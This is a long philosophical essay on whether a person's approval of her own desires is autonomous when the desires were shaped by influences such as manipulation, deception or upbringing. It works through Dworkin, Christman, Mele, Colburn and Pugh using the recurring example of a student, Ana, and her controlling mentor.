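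The circularity objection would defeat procedural independence if bad influences could be described only as those that subvert autonomy. Hypnosis is a counterexample, because we can describe it without mentioning autonomy. But one clear case and a sound form of definition do not amount to a principle, and we still cannot say whether the mentor's coldness is a bad influence without appealing to autonomy. Philosophers have looked for a principle in the person's attitude to how her desire developed, as Christman does, and in how the influence works, such as whether it bypasses her judgment or has to stay hidden from her.

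### The vagueness

Someone could grant all this and still complain that the condition is of little use:

1. A condition that separates good influences from bad ones should help to settle cases on which people disagree.
2. Dworkin separates them by asking whether an influence makes an endorsement alien or subverts a person's faculties.
3. People who disagree about advertising, therapy or religious schooling can agree on all the facts about an influence and still disagree about whether it does either.
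4. So Dworkin's condition does not help to settle those cases.

Haworth's examples of desires that merely "showed up" in a person are a subliminally induced desire for Coke and a brainwashed cult member's desire to sell poppies for eighteen hours a day. Few people would dispute these, but an ordinary television advertisement is a harder case. It might associate a watch with adulthood until a young man wants the watch and thinks well of himself for wanting it. He saw the advertisement, knew what it was for and could have dismissed it, but he never examined the association, as the advertiser had hoped.

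Therapy can be at least as intimate as anything the mentor did. A therapist might suggest to Ana, week after week, that she wants to be a surgeon in order to please a man she admires. This could free her from the mentor's influence or only replace it with the therapist's. Christman allows that if a person needs therapy before she can reflect on her motives, then therapy is necessary for her autonomy. An influence therefore cannot be subversive just because it is deep or because the person depends on whoever exerts it. A religious school gives children settled convictions, which they need in order to reflect at all, and may also teach them, even in the same lesson, that doubt is a sin.

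Ana's history could also fall between the two already described. Her mentor introduces her to a surgeon who quit, but he picks the most bitter one he knows. The mentor is never cold to her, though he is noticeably warmer when she talks about surgery, and he tells her openly that he hopes she will follow him. A sensible person could know all this and still not know whether her approval of her ambition is alien to her.

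In *Limiting Heteronomy*, a thesis on autonomy under oppression, Rodríguez Apólito (2020) finds that procedural theories typically cope with isolated manipulation or coercion and may identify some extreme forms of oppression. They cope badly with influences such as racism and sexism, which affect how a person develops in general. We can compare a person's faculties before and after an isolated interference. But if an influence was present throughout her upbringing, nobody can identify the faculties it subverted, because she never had them free of it.

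People do not agree on which facts determine whether "alien" and "subvert" apply. In the intermediate history, one person will look at whether the mentor hid anything, another at how much pressure Ana was under, and a third at whether she could still change her mind. Learning more about the mentor will not settle their disagreement. Vagueness like that of "bald" would be harmless, because everyone agrees that the answer depends on a man's hair, even when we cannot decide whether he is bald. Dworkin could accept borderline cases of that kind, since he declined to give necessary and sufficient conditions for autonomy.

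Of the three objections, only the regress can defeat a theory outright. It defeats any theory on which endorsement alone makes an attitude a person's own, unless the theorist would call a thoroughly hypnotised person autonomous. It does not defeat procedural independence, which is a different kind of requirement. The circularity and vagueness objections show that Dworkin left the condition unfinished, and both arise because he does not explain what subversion is. Such an explanation would have to avoid the vocabulary of autonomy, permit the smoker's hypnotist while ruling out Ana's, and give a reason that also applies to influences nobody has yet listed.

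## Can the person's own attitude to a desire's history settle the matter?

Dworkin needed an account of which influences subvert a person's judgment. Christman based his on the person's own attitude to the influences rather than on the influences themselves. In *Autonomy and Personal History* and a companion paper of the same year, he proposed roughly that a person's desire is autonomous if she would accept the way she came to have it. In Ana's case, the test is whether she would have let her mentor carry on if she had known exactly how he was turning her into a surgeon. The test doesn't require a list of bad influences, because Ana decides which influences were bad.

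Dworkin requires Ana to endorse her desire, and the only history he considers is how she came to endorse it. Christman instead considers how the desire itself developed, and he does not require her to endorse it.

### The conditions of 1991

Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes Christman's three conditions before criticising them. In plainer words, a person is autonomous with respect to a desire if:

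1. She did not resist the development of the desire when she attended to it, or would not have resisted if she had attended to it.
2. Her lack of resistance did not come about under the influence of anything that inhibits self-reflection.
3. Her reflection is minimally rational and involves no self-deception.

*Liberalism and Individual Positive Freedom* (Christman 1991), the companion paper, explains the terms. Attending to a desire's development means considering a reasonably full description of the reasoning or causes that led to it. Resisting means being moved to try to counteract that process. Inhibiting factors are things that cloud a person's normal ability to reflect, such as drugs or emotional stress. Minimal rationality rules out manifest inconsistencies among the beliefs and desires involved, but does not require the beliefs to be true or well supported.

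In the first of Ana's two histories, the mentor showed her the work, introduced her to surgeons who had quit, and argued with her. She paid little attention to how her ambition was growing, so the test depends on what she would have done if she had. She would have seen an enthusiastic teacher and probably carried on. Nobody had drugged or frightened her, and her thinking was consistent, so her ambition passes the test.

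In the second history he kept the quitters away, turned cold when she spoke of anything else, and pressed her when she was exhausted. Suppose a friend had explained all this to her at eighteen. If she would then have insisted on meeting the quitters, or begun to avoid him, her ambition fails the first condition. If she would not have objected, the result depends on why. Perhaps she had slept for four hours and could not face another of his silences. Exhaustion and fear would then explain her lack of objection, and the ambition would fail the second condition. Or perhaps she half knew what he was doing and would not admit it to herself, which is self-deception and fails the third condition.

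So the test distinguishes two Anas who have the same desire and the same approval of it, which the two-level theory could not do. It also handles the mentor's lie about how rarely surgeons regret their choice. Believing the lie does not make Ana irrational, since her beliefs are false but consistent. But any reasonably full description of how she came to want to be a surgeon would include the lie, and she would presumably have resisted if she had known about it. Christman's first condition therefore covers deception, which Dworkin's wording did not clearly do.

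The test helps most with the intermediate history, in which the mentor introduced Ana to one bitter surgeon who had quit and told her openly that he hoped she would follow him, the mentor. The vagueness objection relied on cases like this one. For Christman, Ana's response decides the matter. She might think that choosing the bitter surgeon was an unfair trick and that she would have gone looking for others, or that any keen teacher would have done the same. Another student might respond differently to the same treatment, and both could be right about themselves.

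The second condition also stops the regress, because it requires only that inhibiting factors be absent, not that Ana endorse their absence. The companion paper adds an exception for people who autonomously choose such factors, provided they made that choice, or a more basic one, with a clear head. This is the same kind of two-part definition that accommodated the smoker who hired a hypnotist.

### Ordinary upbringing

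A test that asks whether someone would have resisted is hard to apply to young children, who often resist even ordinary care. Christman admits that his model assumes adults whose childhoods were not manipulative, which he calls a highly artificial assumption. He thinks the model can still help to evaluate upbringings. An adult can look back at how her parents and teachers formed her character and ask whether she would have wanted them to do it that way. If she would not, or if they manipulated her so thoroughly that she cannot think clearly about it, she is not autonomous with respect to the resulting traits. Otherwise those traits are autonomous, even though she had no say in them at the time.

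This seems right for most childhoods. Ana did not choose her view that work should help others. Her mother passed it on by taking her along to visit sick neighbours and talking about it on the way home. Ana can now see how this happened, and she has no objection. That is enough, even if she didn't invent the value and can't prove that she would have reached it if someone else had raised her.

Christman's test also concerns how a person came to have a desire, not what the desire is for. A woman might have been appalled a year ago at the idea of loving the man she now loves, but that doesn't count against her autonomy. Similarly, Ana might have hated the thought of surgery when she was fifteen and still have no objection to what changed her mind.

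But the test also counts some desires as non-autonomous when nobody has tampered with them. Christman gives the example of his own wish to sleep, which he has because he slept badly and his coffee has worn off. He would rather go on working without this wish, so he concludes that it is not autonomous. He may be right, but tiredness of this kind need not subvert anyone's judgment, so his test is broader than procedural independence. It picks out whatever a person would rather not have had happen to her, which includes more than manipulation.

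### Alice and the heroin

Mele's main objection was that a desire with a good history can later stop being autonomous. *Beyond History* (Weimer 2009) retells his example. Alice, an addiction specialist, decides after careful reflection to make herself a heroin addict so that she can experience certain phenomena directly. She succeeds, but later realises that the experiment is more dangerous than she had thought. She rationally judges that she should get rid of the desire at once, but she can't.

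Alice worked to develop her desire, so she did not resist its development. She chose it with a clear head and without deceiving herself. The desire therefore meets all three conditions, yet she is not governing herself in continuing to have it. Mele concluded that developing a desire autonomously is different from possessing it autonomously, and that both differ from being autonomous about how it influences one's actions. He proposed that possessing a desire autonomously also requires that the person either be able to shed it or not rationally judge it best to shed it.

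Mele also doubted Christman's account of conflicts between desires. Christman held that an irresistible desire need not threaten autonomy. A sprinter in the blocks cannot help lunging forward at the gun, but on his view her start would be unfree only if the urge to run overcame desires to stop. Mele imagines that someone shouts just then and gives her a weak, passing desire to stay where she is. She has met such pranks before and has a considered policy of ignoring them unless she can see something in her way. She runs, and the passing desire does not make her start less autonomous, so conflict alone does not undermine autonomy. Her start would be less autonomous if she judged it best not to run but could not help running, which is close to Alice's position.

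Christman told Mele in correspondence that he wanted to require minimal rationality in the present as well as in reflection on the past. Mele called this a step in a promising direction. It is not clear that the added requirement handles Alice's case, because her judgment is rational and her problem is that it has no effect. To call her irrational in the present, Christman would have to count the clash between her craving and her judgment as an inconsistency, but the sprinter's case shows that a clash of desires can be harmless.

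Christman's published reply, *Defending Historical Autonomy* (1993), extended the model beyond desires to values, character traits and other psychological states. Christman also suggested that defects of motivation belong more naturally under positive freedom, a person's power to put her desires to good effect, than under autonomy. This defence is weak because Christman had treated positive freedom and individual autonomy as equivalent two years earlier, so it is hard to see how Alice could lack one and keep the other.

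Christman acknowledged two other problems more openly. First, the test depends on what a person would have done in a situation that never arose, and incidental details of that situation could change the answer. Ana might have resisted if a tactful friend had told her about the mentor's methods, but not if a rival had. Second, a person's attitude to a trait can differ from her attitude to its history. Christman wrote that he might love being able to play the piano but hate the techniques of the crotchety old teacher who taught him.

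Mele's distinction matters for Ana in the version of her story where she formed her opinion of surgery from her mother's example, and the mentor then spent five years training her to drop any doubt when he frowned. Her ambition passes the 1991 test because its history is blameless, however badly he has damaged her ability to reconsider it. Mele's requirement may not help either. Weimer shows this with a second addict, Beth, who meets the requirement because she has great willpower and could give up heroin if she judged it best. She never will, because the addiction keeps her from thinking about it, and any attempt to do so would end in distraction or in the conclusion that she has everything under control. Weimer argues that Beth must also be both able to recognise when she ought to shed a desire and disposed to do so, which is much the same thing the mentor took from Ana.

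### From resistance to alienation

The piano case is a problem for the 1991 wording. If the pupil would have resisted those lessons, his playing fails the first condition, even though it may be what he values most about himself. In a later essay, *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, Christman revises the test to depend on a person's attitude to the trait in light of its history, not her attitude to the history alone. Someone can think her upbringing was too restrictive and still accept how she turned out, because it was not so restrictive that she wants to disown the results.

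His contrasting case is a woman who is devoted to revolutionary activities only because someone once kidnapped and tortured her. She has suppressed the memory. If learning this would make her disavow her commitment, her autonomy is in question even before she learns it.

Christman calls this reaction "alienation", and it is stronger than mild regret. A person alienated from a trait feels bad about it, experiences it as a constraint, and wants to repudiate it and change it if she can. Baumann (2008), in *Reconsidering Relational Autonomy*, gives the example of Hanna and Peter, who are both fiercely competitive and may share the same background and education. Peter feels alienated from his competitiveness when he reflects on how he developed it, but Hanna does not feel alienated from hers, so only Hanna is autonomous in being competitive.

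The essay also requires that a person be able to change the traits she is alienated from, though not the ones she accepts. This lets Christman answer the case of Alice, which he could not do in 1993, because she repudiates her craving and cannot change it. According to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of his 2009 book, *The Politics of Persons*, he does not make the ability to revise one's commitments a condition of autonomy, because some commitments define people too completely. A devoted father who couldn't stop caring about his children has not lost any autonomy.

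Quante (2012), in *Autonomous by default*, quotes the full conditions from the 2009 book, which apply to a person's basic values and commitments. She must be competent to form effective intentions based on the commitment and have a general capacity to reflect critically on it. It must also be true that if she reflected on it at length, under a variety of conditions and in light of an adequate account of how it arose, she would not feel and judge that she could no longer sustain it as part of an acceptable story of her life. Nothing that distorts reflection may constrain this imagined reflection.

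Ana would have to learn about the mentor's coldness and the surgeons she never met, and think about them on good days and bad ones. If she concluded that she could not remain a surgeon without feeling that she was living out somebody else's plan, her ambition would fail the test. If she thought that the mentor had behaved badly but that surgery was hers now, it would pass. It would have failed the 1991 test in both cases, because she would have resisted at eighteen. The revision's main advantage is that it is more lenient toward people who have made something good out of bad treatment.

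### Quante's objections

Christman had complained that "identification" was ambiguous, but Quante thinks "alienation" is just as ambiguous. It can mean any failure to affirm a trait wholeheartedly, or a rejection so violent that it threatens the person's ability to function. If Christman excludes every degree of alienation, he demands as much as the theories he criticised. Excluding only the violent kind would demand too little, because a person would have to be near a breakdown before we could say they were not autonomous.

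Most people's attitudes lie somewhere between full endorsement and full rejection. Quante points out that a person may endorse a trait with or without reservations, reject it mildly or deeply, consider it unimportant, or put off judging it. Ana has a mixed attitude, since she believes in surgery but feels relieved when a placement falls through. Christman's theory does not specify how much relief would show that her desire is not autonomous.

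Quante also denies that judging oneself unfavourably is a sign of lost autonomy. He argues that critical self-evaluation is an exercise of autonomy whatever its outcome, and that deep alienation does harm because of its disruptive effects on the person, not because of what she concludes. In *The Woody Allen Puzzle*, Killmister likewise argues that theories based on endorsement or non-alienation have difficulty with agents in a condition she calls "authentic alienation". For example, a habitual worrier may dislike her worrying and still recognise it as entirely her own.

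Christman could reply that alienation defeats autonomy when the person cannot get rid of the trait. Quante answers that this relies on the questionable assumption that autonomy is incompatible with determinism. But Christman's reply does not seem to need that assumption. Alice complains that her own judgment makes no difference to her craving. Other people's judgments do affect their cravings, and could do so even in a fully deterministic world.

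Quante's objection to the hypothetical reflection is more damaging. The imagined Ana needs standards by which to judge her history. If they are the actual Ana's standards, whatever has distorted them will also distort the imagined verdict. If they are general assumptions about what people reasonably accept, the test no longer depends on Ana's own view, and it loses the connection with her life that was supposed to be its advantage. Christman wants to use her own standards and relies on the last condition to remove any distortion. Quante points out that the condition about alienation then isn't what decides the matter.

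Quante would rather stop looking for positive conditions for autonomy and presume that people are autonomous until someone gives a good reason to doubt it. On this view, judging someone autonomous ultimately rests on trust. Like Scott's presumption of independence, this puts the burden of proof on whoever doubts Ana's autonomy but leaves open what would meet it.

### When she learns everything and approves

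In *Autonomy and Personal History*, Christman compares his theory with an earlier one by Robert Young. On Young's theory, a person is autonomous if she still identifies with a desire after learning where it came from. Christman objected that fierce conditioning could control whether she identifies with it even after she knew this. He meant his own conditions to handle such cases better.

A patient mentor could achieve the same thing without hypnosis. Suppose he prepared for the day Ana would find out by teaching her, over the years, that severe teachers make great surgeons, that keeping defeatists away from a gifted student is a kindness, and that only the failures complain about it afterwards. At thirty she learns everything he did. She thinks it over for a month, well rested and sober, and talks to friends who are horrified. She concludes that he was right and writes to thank him.

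Ana is not alienated from her ambition. Her view of it is steady, her beliefs are consistent, and she is not deceiving herself. Whether she is autonomous therefore depends on the clause about factors that inhibit or distort reflection.

That clause can be read narrowly, as covering only conditions that, in the words of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, "effectively prevent reflection altogether". The companion paper's examples were drugs and emotional stress. Read this way, the clause is clear, and a psychologist could apply it without any theory of autonomy. But it does not exclude Ana, who has been reflecting for a month.

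The narrow reading also fails to give Christman the verdicts he wants. Christman describes a woman whose culture teaches her fiercely that women should aspire only to serve their husbands. She moves to a society full of other opportunities and stays with an abusive husband who tells her she may leave whenever she likes. Christman writes that she is unfree because her upbringing did not let her reflect on her emerging values in light of reasonable alternatives. But nothing in the story suggests that she is drugged, distressed or incapable of thought. Only a wider reading, which counts a restricted education as inhibiting reflection, supports his verdict.

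He later adopted one. The distorting factors Christman lists in his essay on self-knowledge include intimidation that keeps someone from considering other ideas, and schooling that severely limits her chances to raise questions and reach "minimally independent conclusions". This may well exclude Ana. But we can't tell whether schooling has left someone able to reach such conclusions without knowing what independence is. Baumann observes that Christman's more recent publications use "effective reflection" instead of "procedural independence", but the problem seems to remain.

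As Baumann reconstructs it, the safeguard also depends on the attitude it is supposed to check. An influence disqualifies a person's reflection if it subverts her capacity to reflect and she would feel alienated from it on adequate reflection. Ana doesn't feel alienated from what the mentor did to her. Unless "adequate" already excludes reflection he has shaped, the success of his influence prevents the safeguard from applying to it.

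Baumann also reports a practical test of whether the person can realistically imagine choosing otherwise if she came to value the alternative. This test detects a clumsy mentor's influence. If Ana has never met a contented ex-surgeon and cannot picture one, something is wrong with her reflection. But a more skilled mentor would let her meet several and teach her to pity them, and the test would miss that influence.

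The most useful idea in Christman's later essay is that distorting factors "guarantee" a particular result, which must mean more than that they make it predictable. A woman who learned as a child to abhor cruelty will predictably be glad that she did, and that is no objection to her upbringing. But she could still condemn the way she learned it if she discovered that her parents had beaten her to teach it. So one might ask whether Ana's verdict would change if she heard that the mentor had also forged her reference for another career, or that he had recruited her only to fill a vacancy on his team. If she would thank him whatever he had done, we can't learn anything about his conduct from her approval.

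This version of the clause is an improvement because it mentions neither autonomy nor subversion and excludes the cruder kinds of engineered approval. But it doesn't exclude every kind. The mentor may have given Ana a standard by which forgery is disgraceful and isolation is a kindness. Her verdict then depends on the facts but still favours him. If she also examines how she acquired this standard, she will judge that by the same standard.

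Weimer raises a related doubt about the later theory. He considers psychological twins, two people with exactly similar minds, one of whom got hers through ordinary development and the other through mind control. He argues that the test can't easily distinguish them, because each twin's response depends on her present mind. The twins might still respond differently, since they would be reflecting on different histories. But if the controller has made his victim approve of mind control, her twin approves of it too, so neither will feel alienated and both will pass the test.

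Christman could return to his 1991 wording and ask what the girl would have said at seventeen, before the mentor had changed her standards. If someone had shown her his plan, including his intention to make her grateful, she would very likely have refused. The 1991 question works better in this case but worse in others. The same girl might have refused a demanding teacher who only wanted her to reason well, and at thirty she would rightly be glad that nobody had asked her. A small child has no settled standards to consult. So neither the earlier person nor the later one is always the right judge.

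Jennings (2000), in *Wolf and Christman on autonomy*, classifies Christman's theory as objective, in contrast to theories that let a person's own appraisal of her desires decide the matter. The classification seems right. Ana's attitude to her history can settle the matter when her judgment is working properly, as it is after most upbringings and much doubtful teaching. When the mentor has shaped that attitude too, the answer depends on whether he argued for his view of severe teachers while she was free to dispute it or fixed it in her when she was too tired and anxious to object, since her gratitude is the same in both cases.

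## Can illegitimate influences be picked out by how they work?

We can't tell from Ana's gratitude whether her mentor reasoned with her or wore her down, so the difference has to lie in how he influenced her. Several philosophers have tried to pick out bad kinds of influence by how they work, without first deciding which ones damage autonomy.

### Going around a person's judgment

Mele's 1995 book *Autonomous Agents* contains the best-known attempt. He imagines two philosophers, Ann and Beth (a different Beth from Weimer's heroin addict). Ann works extremely hard and loves it, while Beth has other interests and produces little. Their dean wants more from Beth, so he hires psychologists who secretly brainwash her. They remove the values that compete with philosophy and give her Ann's values instead. Beth reflects on her new passion for work and embraces it.

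Ann and Beth now have the same values and the same approval of them, yet most people think that Ann governs herself in her work and Beth does not. Since their present minds are alike, the difference must lie in how they got them. On Mele's account, which Weimer sets out in detail, a person is compelled to have a value, and so does not possess it autonomously, if:

1. She came to have it in a way that bypassed her capacities for control over her mental life.
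2. Because of this, she is practically unable to shed it.
3. She did not arrange the bypassing herself.
4. She has never had other attitudes that would support her identifying with the value, leaving aside any that are themselves unsheddable results of bypassing she did not ask for.

The capacities in the first condition include assessing and revising one's values rationally and adopting values after informed reflection. A person is practically unable to shed a value if her own psychology stops her from creating the conditions in which she could give it up, and those conditions won't arise in any other way. This inability does not by itself make the value any less her own. Martin Luther reportedly said that he could "do no other", and Weimer thinks it reasonable to regard his convictions as his own. The third condition allows for cases like that of a smoker who hires a hypnotist to help him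 quit.

Mele's account works best on the version of Ana's story in which the mentor hypnotises her, but even there the fourth condition causes trouble. Ana's mother had already taught her that work should help others, and this value gives some support to a career in surgery. If any support is enough, the hypnotised Ana is not compelled. But the same value would support nursing or teaching equally well, so it hardly explains why she approves of surgery in particular. Mele's condition needs a stricter notion of support to correctly count her as compelled.

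In Ana's second history, where the mentor used isolation and coldness, it is hard to say that he bypassed her judgment. Ana noticed his silences, worked out what they meant and adjusted her opinions. She used her judgment throughout, though in conditions that impaired it. We could extend "bypass" to cover weakening a capacity as well as going around it, but we would then need to know how much weakening makes an influence illegitimate.

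Ordinary childhood is the main counterexample. Pugh (2020), in *Autonomy, Rationality, and Contemporary Bioethics*, objects that we all absorb values before we can assess them and cannot shed some of them as adults, so by Mele's standard we are all victims. A defender can answer that small children have not yet developed the capacity to assess values, so their parents cannot bypass it. This answer excuses ordinary parents but, like Noggle's view about a person's first self, it also excuses manipulating small children.

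### Explanations that have to stay hidden

Hypnosis and subliminal advertising have another feature in common, which is that their victims misunderstand why they want what they want. Colburn (2015), in *Authenticity and the Third-Person Perspective*, builds a test on this. A preference is inauthentic, he proposes, if it has a covert explanation, meaning one that is necessarily hidden from the person whose preference it is. More exactly:

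- Some set of true statements, together with general laws such as those of psychology, necessitates the preference.
- The person does not believe all of those statements.
- She could not believe them all while they remained the explanation of her preference.

Under the last condition, simply not knowing where a wish came from does not make the influence behind it illegitimate. Colburn imagines waking up with a wish to climb Ben Nevis and being unable to say why. Perhaps he saw a photograph of the mountain a few days earlier. He could find out about the photograph and still want to climb, so the explanation does not have to stay hidden for the wish to last.

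One case for comparison is the story of a New Jersey cinema that flashed ice cream advertisements on the screen too briefly for anyone to notice. (The market researcher behind the story later admitted that he had faked the evidence.) If the trick had worked and someone had then told a customer about it, she might have stopped wanting ice cream. She might instead have found other reasons for wanting it, which would then explain her preference, or been unable to get rid of the desire and come to see it as an unwanted craving. In each case, she would no longer innocently want ice cream because of the hidden images.

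Colburn thinks this matters because we give people's own views special authority over what is good for them, and that authority weakens when the reasons they give are not what moves them. If I say I want to learn the piano because piano music is valuable, a well-informed observer would normally agree that this is my reason. A fox may say he doesn't want some grapes because they are sour, but the observer would say he doesn't want them because he can't reach them. Colburn thinks Christman's conditions lack a rationale of this kind.

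At nineteen, Ana says she is glad of her ambition because surgery is noble and serious people pursue it. An observer would add that she has never met a contented ex-surgeon and that her mentor's silences frighten her. If believing this would make her stop approving of her ambition, her approval has a covert explanation. But if she would still approve because of what she has since seen in the operating theatre, her approval now has a different explanation and passes the test. The smoker's approval also passes, because she knows all about her hypnotist.

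The difficult case is again the Ana who learns everything at thirty and writes to thank her mentor. Colburn can ask whether she really believes the whole explanation. She knows that her mentor kept the quitters away, but she thinks she agrees with him because severe teachers make great surgeons, when in fact she agrees because he repeated this to her when she was exhausted. If she accepted that, she would have to find better grounds for her opinion or give it up. This reply covers many victims, but not an Ana whose mentor also taught her that people only see the truth about their vocation when they are exhausted, because she could accept the whole explanation and be pleased with it.

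The test also rules out some preferences that seem fine. In an example that Pugh uses against Christman, Alex loathes Ben but hears him give a well-researched speech and is rationally persuaded to support a different policy. Suppose Alex later forgets who gave the speech, and would stop supporting the policy out of spite if he remembered. Ben's speech explains Alex's preference only as long as Alex doesn't know it was Ben's. Colburn could answer that Ben's arguments explain the preference, and that Alex knows those arguments. This is sensible, but it counts the arguments as part of the explanation and leaves out the speaker, presumably because only the arguments bear on whether the policy is good.

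### Does the influence track reasons?

On a third kind of account, a legitimate influence moves someone by showing her reasons for or against a conclusion, while an illegitimate one moves her in a way that does not depend on how good the conclusion is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* describes several versions. Claudia Mills holds that a manipulator offers bad reasons disguised as good ones. Robert Noggle holds that a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards for them, such as by making her feel guilty when she has done nothing wrong. Klenk's *Interpersonal Manipulation* treats manipulation as negligent influence, in which the manipulator does not choose his method for its potential to reveal reasons to the other person.

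These accounts make the mentor's coldness easier to judge, because an observer can find out when he turned cold. If he turned cold when Ana made lazy excuses but listened carefully when she raised serious objections, she could learn something from his manner about the quality of her doubts. If he turned cold at every doubt, he made doubting unpleasant without helping her tell good doubts from bad ones. So we can criticise his coldness without first asking whether it undermined her autonomy.

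The accounts don't have to treat every appeal to emotion as suspect either. Pugh discusses philosopher Anne Barnhill's example of a woman who returns money she has embezzled after her father tells her that he did not raise her to be a thief. Her shame helps her see a strong reason she had been ignoring. A doctor who tells a reluctant patient that she is "being awkward" also uses shame, but the shame reveals nothing about the treatment. According to the encyclopedia, though, once we let some emotional appeals count as rational, we still have to say which ones, which is close to the original question.

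Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, argues against the common assumption that manipulators must bypass or subvert their victims' rational capacities. He considers a politician, Jones, who tries to win religious voters by quoting Scripture he does not believe. Jones does not bypass the voters' reasoning, since his plan relies on them to draw the obvious inference. He might still subvert it, so Gorin examines what subverting someone's reasoning could mean.

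Undermining someone's reasoning could mean actively interfering with it, as when officials frighten the public to pass a security bill. But a manipulator can also exploit an existing weakness. In Gorin's example, Dr Rasmussin wants a ninety-year-old patient to stop demanding a futile treatment. He tells her truthfully that 10 per cent of patients do not survive it, knowing that she would insist on it if he said that 90 per cent do. He has not interfered with her reasoning, but he has prevented it from serving her aims. Yet a doctor could use the same trick to help a severely depressed patient make the choice that fits her own considered judgment, and the trick would then help her reasoning serve her aims.

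Gorin then describes manipulators who use only good arguments. James, who will inherit a fortune from his cousin Jacques, knows Jacques believes that life without God is not worth living. James finds the strongest arguments against God's existence and presents them to him. Jacques is persuaded and kills himself. Because James could be said to have exploited a false belief about what makes life worth living, Gorin adds a case without any such flaw. Someone plans to tell you an outrageous lie in two months and prepares by giving you sound arguments and sensible advice. He then has to leave the country and never tells the lie. Gorin thinks this person manipulated you throughout, although everything he said gave you good reason to trust him.

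Gorin's cases count against a definition of manipulation, but they count less against procedural independence. The person who received two months of excellent advice has a grievance against her adviser, but it does not follow that the opinions she formed from that advice are alien to her. Suppose Ana's mentor only wanted to fill a vacancy on his team, but introduced her to happy ex-surgeons and argued honestly because he correctly predicted that she would still favor surgery. He was using her, and she might be hurt to find out, but her approval rests on the same evidence as if he had been sincere. The usual description of procedural independence as freedom from manipulation is therefore inaccurate, since some manipulation does not impair the victim's judgment.

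The case of Jacques also shows that checking each argument separately is not enough. James presented strong arguments, but he chose them for the side that would make him rich. A mentor who tells Ana only the true things that favour surgery may never give her a bad reason, but she would have heard the same encouraging case however strong the case against it was. The test is whether the mentor's influence as a whole would have let her notice if surgery were a mistake.

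There is also a dispute about which reasons an influence should track. If they are the reasons Ana's own values give her, a mentor who has already altered those values can still track them by reasoning faultlessly with her afterwards. If they are reasons that hold whatever she values, a wise hypnotist who implants only worthwhile ambitions seems to track them too. We can easily exclude the hypnotist by requiring that the reasons affect Ana's approval through her own understanding of them. The mentor is harder to exclude, because we can't say he changed her values for the worse without a view about which values people have reason to hold.

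### Pugh's controlling influences

Pugh writes about medical consent and tries to explain why deception and manipulation undermine it, where the standard account in bioethics merely lists them. His explanation sorts influences by what they do to a person's beliefs and desires. An influence is controlling if it has one of these effects:

- It leads her to hold irrational beliefs.
- It leaves her without a true belief that her decision requires. For example, a man cannot autonomously choose a vasectomy if he does not understand that it will make him infertile.
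- It leads her to have a motivating desire by a route that bypasses her beliefs about the world and about what is good, so that she either does not endorse the desire or endorses it with a preference that does not fit the rest of her character.

Persuasion avoids all three because it works through a person's beliefs, including her beliefs about what is valuable. A doctor may therefore argue with a patient who refuses a life-saving injection to avoid a moment's pain. Pugh also thinks a manipulated desire can become autonomous. If subliminal advertising made you want to give to charity, and you later examined the desire and decided that giving was right, the desire would be autonomous even if you objected to the advertising. He notes that covert manipulation often prevents this in practice, because people don't examine changes they haven't noticed.

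In Ana's case, it matters most whether her approval of surgery fits the rest of her. Her relief when a hospital placement falls through gives Pugh some grounds for suspicion. But a thorough enough mentor could remove the misfit, and then Pugh's explanation of what the mentor did wrong would no longer apply. Friedman's integration view has the same problem.

Beth is the extreme case of this. Her new love of work fits her character perfectly because the psychologists replaced the rest of her character too. Pugh accepts that Beth, like Ann, is therefore autonomous. He imagines that she will be paralysed unless she has brain surgery that is likely to lower her IQ by about five points. The old Beth would have chosen to keep her mobility, but the new Beth refuses the surgery because she cares only about philosophy. Pugh thinks her refusal is clearly autonomous. He suggests that our unease is really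 about moral responsibility, since we may doubt that she should be held responsible for acting on values that somebody else installed.

A hospital should probably respect Beth's refusal, but it could have good reason to do so even if the brainwashing had left her values alien to her. The old Beth can no longer be consulted, and following her earlier preferences would impose a second set of values on Beth without her agreement. So the example supports Pugh's view of how to treat Beth more than his view that her approval is her own.

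### Global and everyday manipulation

The psychologists subjected Beth to global manipulation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes from ordinary manipulation. Global manipulation replaces all or most of a person's beliefs, desires and other attitudes, usually by an extraordinary method such as neurological engineering or intensive indoctrination. The concept comes mainly from debates about free will. Ordinary manipulation includes charm, guilt trips, exaggeration, sulking, and making someone doubt her own judgment so that she will rely on the manipulator's.

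Sripada, in *What Makes a Manipulated Agent Unfree?*, describes two explanations of why global manipulation seems to take away a person's freedom. Those who think free will is incompatible with determinism say that the victim lacks ultimate control over her actions. Many of their opponents say that manipulation has damaged her psychological and volitional capacities. Only the second kind of explanation could help Dworkin, because nobody has ultimate control over where her values came from. But Beth is a problem for it, since she can reason as well as Ann. Weimer points out that a mind-controller does not need to destroy his victim's ability to reflect. He can place the new values at the centre of her identity, so that she judges everything else by them and seldom questions them.

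Everyday manipulation leaves most of a person's values in place, so she can use them to object to it. If Ana's mentor makes her feel guilty about taking a weekend off, she can still remember that she values her friends and that he is being unreasonable. Accounts based on coherence, like Pugh's, therefore handle everyday cases well. They handle global cases badly because no earlier values remain for the new ones to conflict with. As a result, they are more lenient toward the more powerful technique, which is the fault in the bare two-level theory that procedural independence was supposed to correct.

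Pugh could reply that someone who replaces all of a person's values has done something other than interfere with her self-government, and perhaps something worse, such as ending one person's life and starting another's. That is plausible when the replacement happens overnight. But suppose Ana's mentor takes five years. Each small change fits with the earlier ones, and no single conversation replaces her values, but by the end most of them came from him. She has undergone only everyday manipulation, and she has ended up much like Beth. If Beth's approval is her own because it fits the rest of her, Ana's must have become her own at some point in those five years, and it is hard to believe that this happened because the mentor finished replacing her values.

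### How deception and manipulation produce approval

A lie can produce approval by supplying a false premise, as when the mentor tells Ana that surgeons rarely regret their choice. Pugh argues that an omission can do the same. He describes a doctor who tells a patient with motor neurone disease that he will grow weaker but the staff will make him comfortable. The patient concludes that his illness is not very serious. The mentor who kept Ana away from surgeons who had quit may have said nothing false, but he left her without a belief she needed to judge her ambition.

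Pugh thinks that only some false beliefs undermine autonomy. A patient can autonomously agree to an operation that she wrongly expects to succeed. The false beliefs that matter for endorsement are the ones the approval depends on. If Ana would be just as glad of her ambition after learning how many surgeons regret theirs, the lie wronged her but did not produce her endorsement.

Colburn's test applies less clearly to lies. Ana knows that the mentor told her that surgeons rarely regret their choice, and that she believed him. If that is the whole explanation, nothing in it is hidden. If the explanation also includes his knowing that the claim was false, she could not accept the explanation and still be reassured by what he said. The test picks out the lie only on the fuller explanation, and Colburn does not say how far back an explanation must go.

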